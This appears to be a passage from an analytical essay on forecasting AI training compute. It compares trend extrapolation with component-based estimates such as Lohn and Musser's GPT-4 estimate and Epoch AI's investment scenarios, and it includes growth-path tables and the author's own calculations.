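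Lohn and Musser also estimated GPT-4's compute before its release, without using the trend. They assumed it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and applied OpenAI's scaling law.

| Basis | Training compute of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 3.4-month trend, from AlphaGo Zero to March 2023 | 1×10^29 FLOP* |
| Lohn and Musser's assumed size and scaling law | 4×10^25 FLOP* |
| Later estimate | 2×10^25 FLOP |

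*Author's calculations; the trend starts from the 2×10^23 FLOP that analysts then estimated for AlphaGo Zero.*

The estimate from components was within a factor of two, while the curve was too high by a factor of more than 5,000. The component estimate was close partly by luck, because two errors largely cancelled. Lohn and Musser assumed 17.5 trillion parameters, about ten times the later outside estimate, and a scaling law that called for much less data per parameter than developers came to use. They also didn't predict when the model would appear, which is mainly what trend forecasts are for.

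Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a fuller projection, which calculates the compute of the largest training run from hardware investment, price-performance and training duration. The hardware for the largest run in 2030 costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario, $200 billion in the median one and $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

Investment is the most uncertain part of the forecast. Epoch AI says that its range for investment in 2030 spans a factor of about 300, compared with 3 to 10 for hardware efficiency and duration. Investment in the three scenarios spans a factor of only 33 (author's arithmetic), but that is still the widest range. Better forecasts of chips would therefore help much less than knowing how much companies will be willing to spend.

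It also let Epoch AI check the forecast against resources outside the AI industry. Its first median scenario had a $300 billion cluster in 2030. Training all the models in that scenario would have required an implausible amount of electricity, which the history of training compute could not have shown, so Epoch AI cut the figure to $200 billion.

But the median scenario is not fully independent of the curve. Epoch AI calculated spending growth by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in price-performance and duration, rather than by fitting a trend to spending, so multiplying the three growth rates together necessarily gives the old trend. Its backtests also used the compute trend alone to predict the number of new models above four compute thresholds in 2024. The predictions missed by 5 on average with data up to 2022 and by 8.5 with data up to 2019. These results support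 short extrapolations but don't test the component method.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that several independent trend lines can increase confidence when they agree. Few trends in AI are independent. Lafond and colleagues had a similar problem in their 2017 comparison of cost forecasts. When a forecast from the time trend was wrong, one based on cumulative production was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between two such forecasts adds little confidence beyond what either gives alone.

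Splitting growth into components is most useful when someone knows that one of them will change. The table compares the plain trend with a path on which training runs stop getting longer in mid-2027 and the leading developers run out of extra chips in mid-2029. It assumes that the largest run then takes a constant share of a developer's compute.

| Growth in training compute | July 2025 to July 2030 | July 2025 to July 2035 |
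|---|---|---|
| 5x a year throughout | 3,100-fold | 9.8 million-fold |
| 5x until mid-2027, 3.6x until mid-2029, then 2.5x | 810-fold | 79,000-fold |

*Author's calculations.*

After five years the two paths differ by a factor of 4, well inside the random walk's range of 19x either way for the same s and m as before. After ten years they differ by a factor of about 120, still within the random walk's range of 160x. But a forecaster shouldn't treat this gap as noise, because both of these limits lower the growth rate, while random shocks can go either way.
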